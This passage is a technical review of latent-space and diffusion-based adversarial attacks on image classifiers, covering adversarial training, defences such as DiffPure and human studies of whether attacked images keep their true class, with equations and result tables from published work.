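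Adversarial training didn't protect the classifier against Dunn and colleagues' own attack. In each round, they retrained the generator against the current classifier, added 80,000 of the generator's images to the training set and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. After 30 rounds, the generator could still learn to produce images that the classifier got wrong over 80% of the time. But they describe no human labelling for these rounds. The labels especially need checking here because, as the classifier learns more of the ways to draw each digit, changing the true class becomes one of the few ways left to alter its answer.

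In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used StyleGAN, whose latent variables separate broad features, such as viewpoint and furniture, from fine detail. Their attack changes these variables in small gradient steps, usually two to ten, and stops as soon as the classifier is wrong. For training, they used only images that fooled the classifier within ten steps, to leave out unrealistic ones.

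| Task | Accuracy on ordinary images, before and after training | Accuracy under the latent attack, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of scene | 88.9%, 89.5% | 0.0%, 78.4% |
| Female or male faces | 95.7%, 96.2% | 0.0%, 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1%, 96.5% | 0.0%, 76.4% |

The gains on ordinary images are small, and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs, but accuracy didn't fall, whereas adversarial training with pixel attacks cut it to 81.2% on the scenes. The network trained with pixel attacks kept 56.7% accuracy under a pixel attack but only 6.3% under the latent attack. Training on latent-space examples gave some protection against the pixel attack, with 39.4% accuracy. It also helped against three other attacks not used in training, which distort shapes, change colours or make changes that are hard to see.

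Poursaeed and colleagues had people label 4,800 adversarial images of scenes, cars and cats. The majority vote matched the intended class for 99.2% of them, far more than in the studies on digits. This is strong evidence that latent-space examples can be valid on photographs. But an ordinary classifier is fooled after a few small steps, so the true class is unlikely to change. Poursaeed and colleagues don't describe a separate check of the images that still fool classifiers trained to resist attack.

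They didn't have people label the faces by gender either. *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that the attack made some women's faces more masculine and removed some men's beards. Many people might label those faces differently after the attack too, so the trained classifier may be right about some of the 16.4% of attacked faces it still gets "wrong".

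When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on Song and colleagues' images instead, accuracy under that attack rose from 12.8% to 84.5% on digits, from 14.9% to 86.4% on house numbers and from 16.2% to 85.9% on faces. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that requiring two classifiers to disagree makes the images worse. This can't fully explain the result for digits if they kept the original settings, which don't use the auxiliary classifier in the search.

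Wrong labels could be another cause. People had rejected between 9% and 16% of Song and colleagues' images made against adversarially trained networks. If the new training images were similar, the classifier learned from many mislabeled pictures. Even a classifier that agreed with people on every image would then score only about 84% to 91%, and the trained classifiers scored 84.5% to 86.4%. This overlap may be a coincidence, since the attacks were on different networks, but the generator still limits the accuracy a classifier can reach when it is measured against requested labels.

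### Training against both kinds of attack

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to compare pixel and latent training on images whose manifold was known exactly. They trained StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, then replaced each photograph with the closest image the generator could produce, so all the resulting images lie on the generator's manifold.

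Their combined method trains the classifier on the worst pixel change $\delta$ and the worst latent change $\lambda$ for each image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),y_i\big)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $w_i$ for the image's code in StyleGAN's intermediate latent space. The pixel limit $\epsilon$ is 4/255, or about 0.016, and the latent limit $\eta$ is 0.02. The results below are for 7,200 test images.

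| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under pixel attack | Under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Each kind of training protects mainly against its own kind of attack. Latent training improves accuracy on unaltered images but gives almost no protection against pixel changes. Combined training keeps nearly all the pixel robustness and much of the latent robustness. Under an artificial fog attack, accuracy was 31.78% with combined training and 19.76% with pixel training. On the original photographs, it was 74.72% with combined training and 67.21% with ordinary training.

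None of these networks comes close to resisting the latent attack, which still succeeds on most images even after latent training. Lin and colleagues observed that the attack had to make stronger changes to meaningful parts of the picture to fool the networks with latent training. Such changes are also the most likely to alter the image's true class. The researchers didn't have people check whether the class had changed, and knowing the manifold exactly doesn't rule that out.

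The top row also has the same two figures that *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* gives for ImageNet. Both pairs probably come from a single experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence that latent attacks defeat ImageNet classifiers.

### Newer defences and the rank of the 2018 ones

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) attacks a detector of AI-generated images by searching the generator's initial latent code. Every output is AI-generated whatever the code, so the true class can't change, and any output the detector accepts as real is an error. Training on these examples raised a detector's average score from 79.19 to 94.63, while training on pixel attacks helped much less. But the score measures how well the detector generalises, not how well it resists attack, so a new latent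 search might still fool it.

Other defences clean the input before classifying it. One of them, DiffPure, regenerates each image with a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise. In tests reported in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, DiffPure weakened a pixel attack, but a diffusion-based attack called AdvDiff succeeded more often after the cleaning. This makes sense if the AdvDiff image already resembles what the diffusion model would generate and has little adversarial noise to remove.

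It is unclear how the 2018 defences rank today against latent-space attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, finds no benchmark specifically for adversarial inputs made with diffusion models, and no single standard benchmark for attacks on image classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, mainly covers small perturbations. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training, although the 2018 digit networks are now historical. The same paper improves adversarial training with synthetic images and features from diffusion models, and tests the resulting classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

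Even claims of robustness to small perturbations need care. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts that Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed to have beaten the RobustBench leaderboard, but Zhang and colleagues showed with attacks adapted to the model that it was still very vulnerable. Stronger classifiers also raise the question of whether pixel attacks preserve an image's true class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a standard set of pixel attacks still fooled a then state-of-the-art CIFAR-10 network on 2,629 images, and three people labeled each one to check whether it was still valid.

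## Do diffusion-based examples fool current image classifiers?

Most recent latent-space attacks use diffusion models instead of GANs, and they usually fool ordinary image classifiers. An attacker who has a classifier's gradients or class probabilities can make it misclassify between two thirds and nearly all of the images, even if it is a large transformer. Images made to fool one classifier tend to fool others less often, and part of their success against those other classifiers probably comes from images that don't clearly show their intended class.

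### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a real image $x_0$:

$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\beta_t\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\beta_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image is left. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Subtracting the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ gives an estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0=(x_t-\beta_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$. A single estimate is usually poor, so to make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it. The early steps set the layout, and the later ones add fine detail.

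A text prompt $y$ steers the result. At each step the program runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+\omega\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,y)-\epsilon(x_t)\big]$$

A larger $\omega$ makes the image follow the prompt more strictly.

Stable Diffusion, the openly available model behind most of these attacks, works on a compressed version of the image. Its autoencoder shrinks each side of the image eightfold and stores four numbers at each position in the resulting grid, so a 512-by-512 photograph becomes a latent code of 16,384 numbers.

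### Changing the latent code of a photograph

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which starts from an existing photograph:

1. Encode the photograph and run the denoising backwards for a few steps. This "inversion" gives a slightly noisy code from which the model can rebuild the photograph.
2. Adjust the code by gradient descent so that a classifier gets the rebuilt image wrong.
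3. Denoise the adjusted code and decode it.

Inverting further gives the attack more freedom to change the image but also distorts it more, so DiffAttack uses only the last few steps. During denoising, the diffusion model produces a map of which parts of the image belong to the class name in the prompt. DiffAttack adds a loss term that flattens this map, in the hope that an image that confuses the diffusion model will also confuse other classifiers. A second added term keeps the image's overall structure close to the original. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried adjusting the prompt's numerical code instead of the image's, but the resulting images rarely fooled other classifiers.

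ACA, a content-based attack from 2023, also optimises a latent code with Stable Diffusion but changes the picture more freely. *Latent Transfer Attack* skips the diffusion steps. It encodes the photograph with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, takes 150 gradient steps on the latent code and decodes the result. Each step averages the classifier's loss over four random resizings and crops, so that the attack still works on classifiers that preprocess images differently. A penalty discourages pixel changes above 16/255, and every ten steps the attack slightly blurs the change in the latent code.

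These attacks need gradients from some classifier. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, use only the target's class probabilities. Their program inverts a photograph over the last 5 of 20 denoising steps. At each step it nudges the code $x$ in random directions $u_1,\dots,u_q$ and measures how each nudge changes $S$, the log-probability of the most likely wrong class:

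$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{\eta}\,u_k$$

The program estimates the gradient $\hat g$ by adding the nudges that raise $S$ and subtracting those that lower it. It then moves every number in the code by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of $\hat g$. With the larger of the two main budgets, this takes at most 720 queries per image, whereas Zhao and colleagues' random search could need hundreds of thousands.

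### Steering a new image towards an error

*AdvDiff* (2023) starts from pure noise instead of a photograph. The prompt names one class, such as "burger". At every step, the program adds the classifier's gradient towards another class, such as "banana". One might expect the resulting image to show a burger with some features of a banana.

In practice, the result is usually the burger the diffusion model would have generated anyway, plus a faint perturbation. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) show in *NatADiff* that the images with and without the classifier's gradient barely differ. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural photographs, while the gradient pulls it towards the nearest input that the classifier labels as a banana. For an ordinary classifier, that input is a burger with almost invisible noise, so the image can stay close to natural photographs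 and still be classified as a banana.

NatADiff tries to prevent this in two ways. It averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens faint noise because such noise rarely survives a crop or a rotation. It also asks the diffusion model for features of both classes. If $v$ is the difference that a prompt makes to the predicted noise and $g$ is the classifier's gradient towards "banana", scaled to length 1, each step uses

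$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{\text{burger}}+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{banana and burger}}-s\,\beta_t\,g$$

The weights $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ set the strength of each part, and $\mu$, which starts at 0.2, sets how much of the second class to mix in. If the classifier isn't fooled, the program can increase $\mu$ and $s$ and sample again.

The attack now produces visible changes, but these may also change the true class. A picture of a burger beside a banana has two reasonable labels, so a classifier that labels it "banana" is not clearly wrong. In the main version, the program picks the wrong class whose name is closest in meaning to the right one. For a dog, that might be a similar breed, and a blend of the two may not clearly belong to either.

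### Why thousands of latent numbers matter

The digit GANs in earlier experiments had codes of only 64 numbers. Such a generator can't produce most patterns of faint speckle, so an attacker has to change the shape of the digit.

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder has to rebuild almost any photograph, including the grain of a wall or the fur of a cat, so its code includes numbers for fine local texture. An attack can alter these numbers to change a classifier's answer without changing what the picture shows. *SCA* (2024), a related attack, claims that inversion places an image on a low-dimensional manifold of natural images, so that changes made there look natural. But inversion turns one code into another of the same length, so it doesn't remove any directions. Denoising afterwards tends to remove unlikely patterns, but the near-invisible changes from AdvDiff's method show that harmful ones can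 survive.

The changes don't look like those of an ordinary pixel attack either. *Latent Transfer Attack* compared the original and attacked versions of 100 photographs and found that most of the difference was in low frequencies, meaning broad, smooth patches, and that it was concentrated on the main object. Pixel attacks spread more of their change over fine detail. In the examples that Chen, Cheng and colleagues show, their attack mainly alters textures, such as those of a licence plate or the ground.

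An attack that adds a smooth patch of discolouration can preserve the true class more easily than a search through a GAN's small latent code, because the discolouration doesn't change what the image depicts. But few cameras would produce that particular discolouration, so the errors the attack causes may be less informative about how a classifier handles photographs in real use.

These changes aren't always small. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. The nominal limit is 16/255, or about 0.063, so the average image must exceed it. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already changes pixels by about 0.050. A pixel attack with a strict limit of 16/255 couldn't make changes this large, so comparisons with such attacks probably favor the latent attack.

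People noticed the changes too. In the eight-person study, participants saw one image at a time, drawn from 50 per method and 50 untouched photographs. They judged 91.5% of the untouched photographs to be originals, but only 19.0% of the images from *Latent Transfer Attack*. The two pixel attacks scored 19.2% and 11.5%, and DiffAttack scored 57.0%. With so few participants the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two latent attacks is large.

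### Direct attacks

Most of these papers report an attack success rate, which the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification. In practice, researchers usually count successes without checking each example's true class.

Collins and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers using each one's own gradients. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are ordinary convolutional networks, and ViT-H is a very large vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and compares them with one another. The table gives the share of images that each classifier got "wrong".

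| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 5.3% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Pixel attack | 99.4% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| AdvDiff's method | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| NatADiff | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

None of the three classifiers resists a direct attack. DiffAttack and ACA have lower success rates, perhaps because they must stay close to a given photograph, while the last two methods can generate any image that fools the classifier. NatADiff also makes repeated attempts, which helps explain its near-perfect rates, as restarts did for Song and colleagues.

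Image quality varied more than the success rates. A second version of NatADiff targeted a randomly chosen wrong class instead of a similar one. It still fooled ViT-H 98.5% of the time, but the images were visibly damaged. Their FID, a score that compares the statistics of two collections of images and is lower when they are more alike, was 88.0, compared with about 66.5 for the images made to fool the two convolutional networks. Collins and colleagues conclude that the damage inflated the success rate. We would expect such damage if a stronger classifier forces the search to distort the image more. However, FID doesn't measure whether the true class changed, because a neat picture of a banana would score well even if the intended class was a burger.

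Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested their query-based attack on a wider range of classifiers. Before the attack, eleven ordinary networks misclassified 10.6% of 1,000 photographs on average, and four adversarially trained ones misclassified 16.8%. The next table shows each group's average error rate after the attack. It also includes four attacks that Chen, Cheng and colleagues made on other classifiers and then tested on these. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, has its own column because it behaved more like the transformers.

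| Attack | Four older convolutional networks | ConvNeXt | Four transformers | Four adversarially trained networks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, by queries | 91.5% | 77.7% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 59.6 |
| APA, transferred | 87.1% | 76.0% | 79.6% | 83.5% | 72.0 |
| NatADiff, transferred | 68.3% | 61.8% | 63.0% | 65.5% | 66.1 |
| ACA, transferred | 64.7% | 52.3% | 56.0% | 64.6% | 64.8 |
| DiffAttack, transferred | 63.7% | 52.2% | 57.8% | 56.1% | 65.4 |

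The direct attack's FID is the closest to that of the unaltered photographs, which is 57.8. Its success depends heavily on the number of queries. With 30 queries per step, ResNet-50 and a mid-sized transformer still classified an average of 53.9% of images correctly, but this fell to 7.4% with 240. A version that also steers the denoising towards the most likely wrong class raised the average error rate on the eleven ordinary networks from 87.9% to 93.9%, but also raised the FID to 67.4. Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that this steering can add features of the other class. They didn't have people label the images, so some of the extra "errors" could be correct answers.

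### A direct attack that a clinician checked

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, asked a clinician to read the attacked images. Their program encodes an X-ray, adds noise, and then removes the noise in a single estimate, guided by the prompt "chest X-ray image of … pathology" with an invented word in the gap. The program trains the text encoder until the rebuilt X-ray fools the classifier, while keeping the diffusion model and the classifier fixed.

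They measured performance by the chance that a network scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Network | One disease, before and after the attack | Many diseases, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.79, 0.39 | 0.83, 0.49 |
| ResNet | 0.76, 0.56 | 0.78, 0.45 |
| EfficientNet | 0.68, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.44 |

The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the attacked images in the single-disease case, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), but for only 73.8% with the networks that detect many diseases at once. The attack on those networks succeeds only if the network misses every disease present, and this harder goal may lead it to change more of the image.

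The atelectasis result is good evidence that a diffusion-based attack can cause real errors, and a trained reader's judgment of an X-ray is much better than an image-quality score. But Pal, Narayanan and colleagues call the assessment initial and want several radiologists to repeat it. The classifiers were also mediocre before the attack, so the result doesn't show how often a radiologist's diagnosis would stay the same after an attack on a highly accurate classifier.

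### Transferred attacks

In tests by Collins and colleagues, standard pixel attacks barely transferred to other networks. One made against ViT-H changed the other eight networks' error rates by at most about 3.5 percentage points. NatADiff's images, made against ResNet-50, fooled the other ordinary convolutional networks 68% to 72% of the time, the smaller transformers 64% to 67%, and ViT-H 45%.

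These figures need a comparison with images that Stable Diffusion generates from the same prompts without an attack, but the "none" row in Collins and colleagues' table uses real photographs. Their results for AdvDiff's method suggest that networks would misclassify unattacked generated images much more often than photographs. Using ViT-H's gradients and random wrong classes, the method produced images that the eight other networks each misclassified between 31.9% and 36.0% of the time. The method alters images only faintly, and faint changes from a pixel attack hardly transferred, so much of this error probably comes from the generator. For example, ImageNet has one class called "crane" for the bird and another for the machine, so a prompt with only the class name could easily produce an image of the wrong one. If networks would misclassify about a third of the images without any attack,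 roughly half of NatADiff's transferred successes may not be due to the attack.

ACA raises a similar doubt. Its images fooled Swin-B, one of the transformers, 49.3%, 48.8% and 49.7% of the time, depending on which of the three classifiers supplied the gradients. DiffAttack's rate on the same network varied from 22.3% to 42.4%. ACA's success seems to depend very little on that choice, as we would expect if its images confuse any classifier because their content has changed. In one of Chen, Cheng and colleagues' examples, ACA added a second aircraft to the scene.

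APA has the highest transferred rates in the second table but also the worst FID, and Chen, Cheng and colleagues point to visible artefacts such as a distorted brick wall. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), which introduced APA, separates the task into two stages, one for keeping the image visually consistent with the photograph and one for fooling the classifier.

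*Latent Transfer Attack* reports even higher rates. Its images, made against ResNet-50, fooled four other convolutional networks between 82.9% and 96.3% of the time and four transformers 86.5% of the time on average. The hardest to fool was ViT-B/16, at 71.3%, compared with 49.5% for the best competing attack. But the settings that strengthen the attack also make it more noticeable. Without the blurring step, the average success rate rose from 89.9% to 98.2%, and the FID worsened from 97 to 128. The two papers calculate FID on different sets of images, so these values aren't comparable with those in the table. DiffAttack, the only attack in this test whose images people often took for unaltered photographs, had an average success rate of 51.1%.

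### Adversarially trained networks

Chen, Cheng and colleagues attacked both an ordinary Inception-v3 network and three adversarially trained versions of it, which provides a fairly clean test of adversarial training. Their direct attack produced error rates of 95.0% on the ordinary network and 89.9%, 91.9% and 93.0% on the trained ones. With transferred attacks, DiffAttack's rate fell from 65.5% on the ordinary network to between 57% and 59% on the trained ones, while ACA's stayed almost the same. Training against pixel attacks therefore gave little protection against diffusion-based attacks, just as it gave little against GAN-based ones.

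In *Latent Transfer Attack*, adversarial training seems to help more, since the success rate against a defended network was only 57.6% with ResNet-50 as the source. Even that figure may overstate the attack's effect, because six pixel attacks, made against three source networks, all scored between 40.9% and 46.6% on the same defence. Such similar results suggest that the defended network misclassifies about 40% of ordinary photographs, in which case the latent attack caused fewer than 20 percentage points of the errors. The latent attack did better against DiffPure, the defence that regenerates each image, scoring 63.9% while its competitors scored at most 35.5%. A diffusion model is probably less likely to treat smooth changes that follow the object as noise.

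All three ImageNet comparisons use kinds of adversarially trained networks that date from 2017 and 2018, so they don't show how the current leaders on RobustBench would do. On X-rays, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues found that adversarial training with 75% attacked images raised a classifier's score under the diffusion attack from 0.44 to 0.54, far below the 0.80 it scored on ordinary X-rays.

### Large vision-language models

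None of these experiments tests an attack on a large vision-language model, which can describe an image in free text or answer questions about it. Collins and colleagues use CLIP, but only to find class names with similar meanings. *Latent Transfer Attack* leaves multimodal targets to future work. The strongest target tested is therefore ViT-H, which Collins and colleagues call the state of the art in image classification. An attack on a vision-language model would need a different measure of success, since "a burger with a banana next to it" could be a correct answer for an image on which a single label would count as an error.

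### Does success fall with accuracy?

Chen, Cheng and colleagues' results fit the idea that more accurate classifiers are harder to fool. Their direct attack fooled ConvNeXt and Swin-B least often, and both generally classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than the older convolutional networks. Two versions of DeiT, a transformer, allow a closer comparison because they differ mainly in size. Under attack, the larger version, which is usually more accurate, had an error rate of 81.5%, compared with 85.9% for the smaller one.

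The other studies don't show this pattern. ViT-H was the hardest network to fool with images transferred from ResNet-50, but it also made the most errors on ordinary photographs. Among the other seven networks, the correlation between error rate on ordinary photographs and NatADiff's success is almost exactly zero. On X-rays, ResNet scored highest under the single-disease attack, although DenseNet was more accurate before the attack.

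None of these studies varies accuracy alone. The networks also differ in design, size and training data, and a transferred attack works better when the source and target networks are similar. A proper test would involve training one design on different amounts of data, as Stutz and colleagues did with small networks, and attacking each version directly with the same number of queries. People would then need to label the resulting images, so that images whose true class has changed don't count as classifier errors.

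## Do people still see the intended class?

People often still see the intended class in images that fool a classifier. In the studies that asked them, they saw it in between 9% and 100% of the recognisable images, depending on the attack and the dataset. There is some evidence that this share falls as the classifier improves.

Many studies ask people whether an image looks real or has been altered, instead of which class they see in it. Zhao and colleagues asked whether handwriting looked real, and *Latent Transfer Attack* asked whether images had been altered. The answers to these questions don't show whether the classifier was wrong.

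### Do people notice the changes?

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice the changes that six unrestricted attacks make to ImageNet photographs. Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while NCF and cAdv recolour separate regions. The other three, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, use diffusion models. AdvPP searches for images that fool the classifier while keeping the content of the original.

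The 346 participants first took a colour-blindness test and then had to spot the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images served as attention checks. In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) describe an early plan to invite 690 people per attack, but simulations based on the first three experiments later showed that 50 were enough.

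Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can miss a difference between two groups when the study is too small. An attack passes the equivalence test only if the data show that the mean ratings of attacked and unaltered images differ by less than 0.2 points, and all six attacks failed.

| Attack | Method | Photographs on which it fooled the classifier | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, unaltered |
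|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

Even for AdvPP, the gap is more than five times the tolerance. These participants knew they were looking for edits and had just practised finding them, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. The attacks also had to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which may have required larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that NCF and cAdv made more visible changes to their photographs than appear in the original papers' sample images, and they suggest the robust target as one possible reason.

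These success rates add a newer network to the earlier evidence on adversarial training, which came from networks of 2017 and 2018. In Collins and colleagues' tests, DiffAttack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 92.5% of images and ACA on 78.8%. Both rates are below 50% against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Fazlija and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different photographs, and Fazlija and colleagues chose ones that their target classified correctly with high confidence.

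### Why a visible change can still expose an error

Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions: people must give the altered image the same class as the original, the classifier must get it wrong, and people must not notice the alteration. Their experiment with human participants tested only the third condition. Whether people notice the alteration matters to an attacker who has to get an image past a human moderator, but it doesn't affect whether the classifier made a mistake.

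NCF gave one of the study's photographs, from ImageNet's "green lizard" class, an unnatural red colouring. Most people would immediately notice the edit and still see a lizard. It is harder to say whether it is still a *green* lizard, since colour is part of what defines the class. ACA raises more serious doubts because its outputs, as Fazlija and colleagues describe them, are entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. Some of those objects may well have changed class, and we can't tell which ones from a rating of "definitely modified".

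Automatic scores were a poor substitute for human judgement, even on whether an image had been altered. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight scores, NCF ranked first, although people found its changes the easiest to spot. One of the eight, the Fréchet distance, compares the statistics of two sets of images, as FID does. It tends to be higher for small sets, and AdvPP succeeded on only about 240 photographs while NCF succeeded on over 2,700, so part of NCF's lead is probably an artefact of set size. Answers from GPT-4o, a vision-language model, matched people's more closely. It flagged about 90% of the images from four attacks as altered, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

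### Recognisable images that have changed class

Software engineers have studied more directly whether people still see the intended class, because a tester who reports a bug has to know the right answer. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) presents a testing tool that searches the latent space of an autoencoder. The tool changes one number in the latent code by a random amount, keeps the change if the decoded image scores better on the tester's goal, and then moves to the next number. With the same goal, a search over raw pixels produced static, while the latent search produced something like a digit. Kang and colleagues judged this by eye. They also used the tool to find images whose class is unclear even to people. Such images help testers explore a decision boundary, but a classifier's answer on them can't be clearly wrong.

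*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) had 220 people label images from SINVAD and four other tools. Every image was supposed to show a 5 or a pizza, and a classifier had labelled it as something else. Each tool produced 100 handwritten digits, 100 house numbers and 20 ImageNet pictures, except that DeepJanus couldn't handle ImageNet. Two people labelled each image, and they could answer that it showed no digit or no real-world object.

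Riccio and Tonella call an image "valid" if people can confidently give it any label from the task's list, so a 5 that has turned into a clear 6 counts as valid. The table below calls valid images "recognisable". Each cell gives the share of images that people recognised, followed by the share of recognised images that kept their class.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
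|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| SINVAD | Latent code | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Inner layers of a generator | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

SINVAD's house-number images show that an image can be realistic without keeping its original class. The two raters agreed that 67 of the 100 images were recognisable, but at most about six of those were still 5s. A tester who counted every changed prediction would have reported 100 bugs. The classifier may have misclassified some of the other recognisable images, for example by labelling a clear 1 as a 7, but Riccio and Tonella count only images that kept their original class.

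The two tools that search a generative model kept the intended class much more often on ImageNet than on digits, and people still saw a pizza in most of the images they could recognise. One likely reason is that a small change to a stroke can turn a 5 into a 6 or a 3, while few small changes turn a pizza into another object. Another is that the ImageNet classifier, VGG16, makes far more errors on its task than LeNet does on digits, so the search probably didn't have to go as far to find an error. The samples are small, however, so a tool that keeps the class in all 20 of its images could still have a true rate as low as about 86%.

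Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators. Each uses an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data and rejects images that it can't rebuild well. The validators matched people's judgement of whether an image was recognisable 78% of the time. But they accepted at least 97% of SINVAD's handwritten digits, over 40% of which had changed class.

### Are the failures of better classifiers harder to read?

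An earlier experiment comes close to varying accuracy alone. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) trained two digit classifiers with the same design and data, but gave one a much lower learning rate. One reached 99.11% accuracy and the other 84.34%. They then used their tool, DeepJanus, to search for digits that each classifier got wrong. DeepJanus moves the control points of a digit's outline instead of changing a neural network's latent code, so its changes also look like handwriting.

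Twenty people each labelled nine of the failures, with one person per image. They gave the intended digit for 82 of the 90 images that fooled the weaker classifier, but only 69 of the 90 that fooled the better one (p = 0.014). Even when they were right, they were much less confident about the better classifier's failures, averaging 0.46 against 1.52 on a scale from −2 to +2. In a second survey, two people compared each pair of failures, one from each classifier. Both found the weaker classifier's image easier to read in 77 pairs, and the better classifier's in four.

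The same study also searched for roads where a simulated self-driving car left its lane. A written standard could replace the raters for this task, because American design guidelines set a minimum radius for bends at a given speed. Roads that met the guideline accounted for 56 of 229 failures with the weaker steering network and 1 of 142 with the better one.

These results are consistent with the worry that a search must distort images more to fool a more accurate classifier. They also show that the problem can be moderate, since people still saw the intended digit in about three quarters of the images that fooled a 99% accurate network.

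A similar effect appears in pixel attacks, where a small limit on the change is supposed to preserve the image's class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 network, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The network still classified 73.71% of the attacked images correctly, a record in 2024. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

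By that rule, 727 of the images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same class as the network, because the attack had produced a convincing object of that class. In the other invalid images, people could see no clear object. The rule is lenient, since it accepts an image that two people confidently misread if a third confidently gets it right. However, CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to recognize even before an attack. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so the attack accounts for much of the difficulty.

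People's average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90% if they classified all the remaining attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that the robustness of networks trained by current methods would level off near 90%, based on how robustness grows with computing power and data. They conclude that the usual test can't be solved completely, because some of its "correct" labels no longer fit the images.

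Newer networks may have beaten the 2024 record, and invalid images could make up a larger share of their remaining failures. If a better network corrected half of the 1,902 valid failures and none of the invalid ones, the invalid share would rise from 28% to 43%.

### Telling a classifier's mistake from a generator's defect

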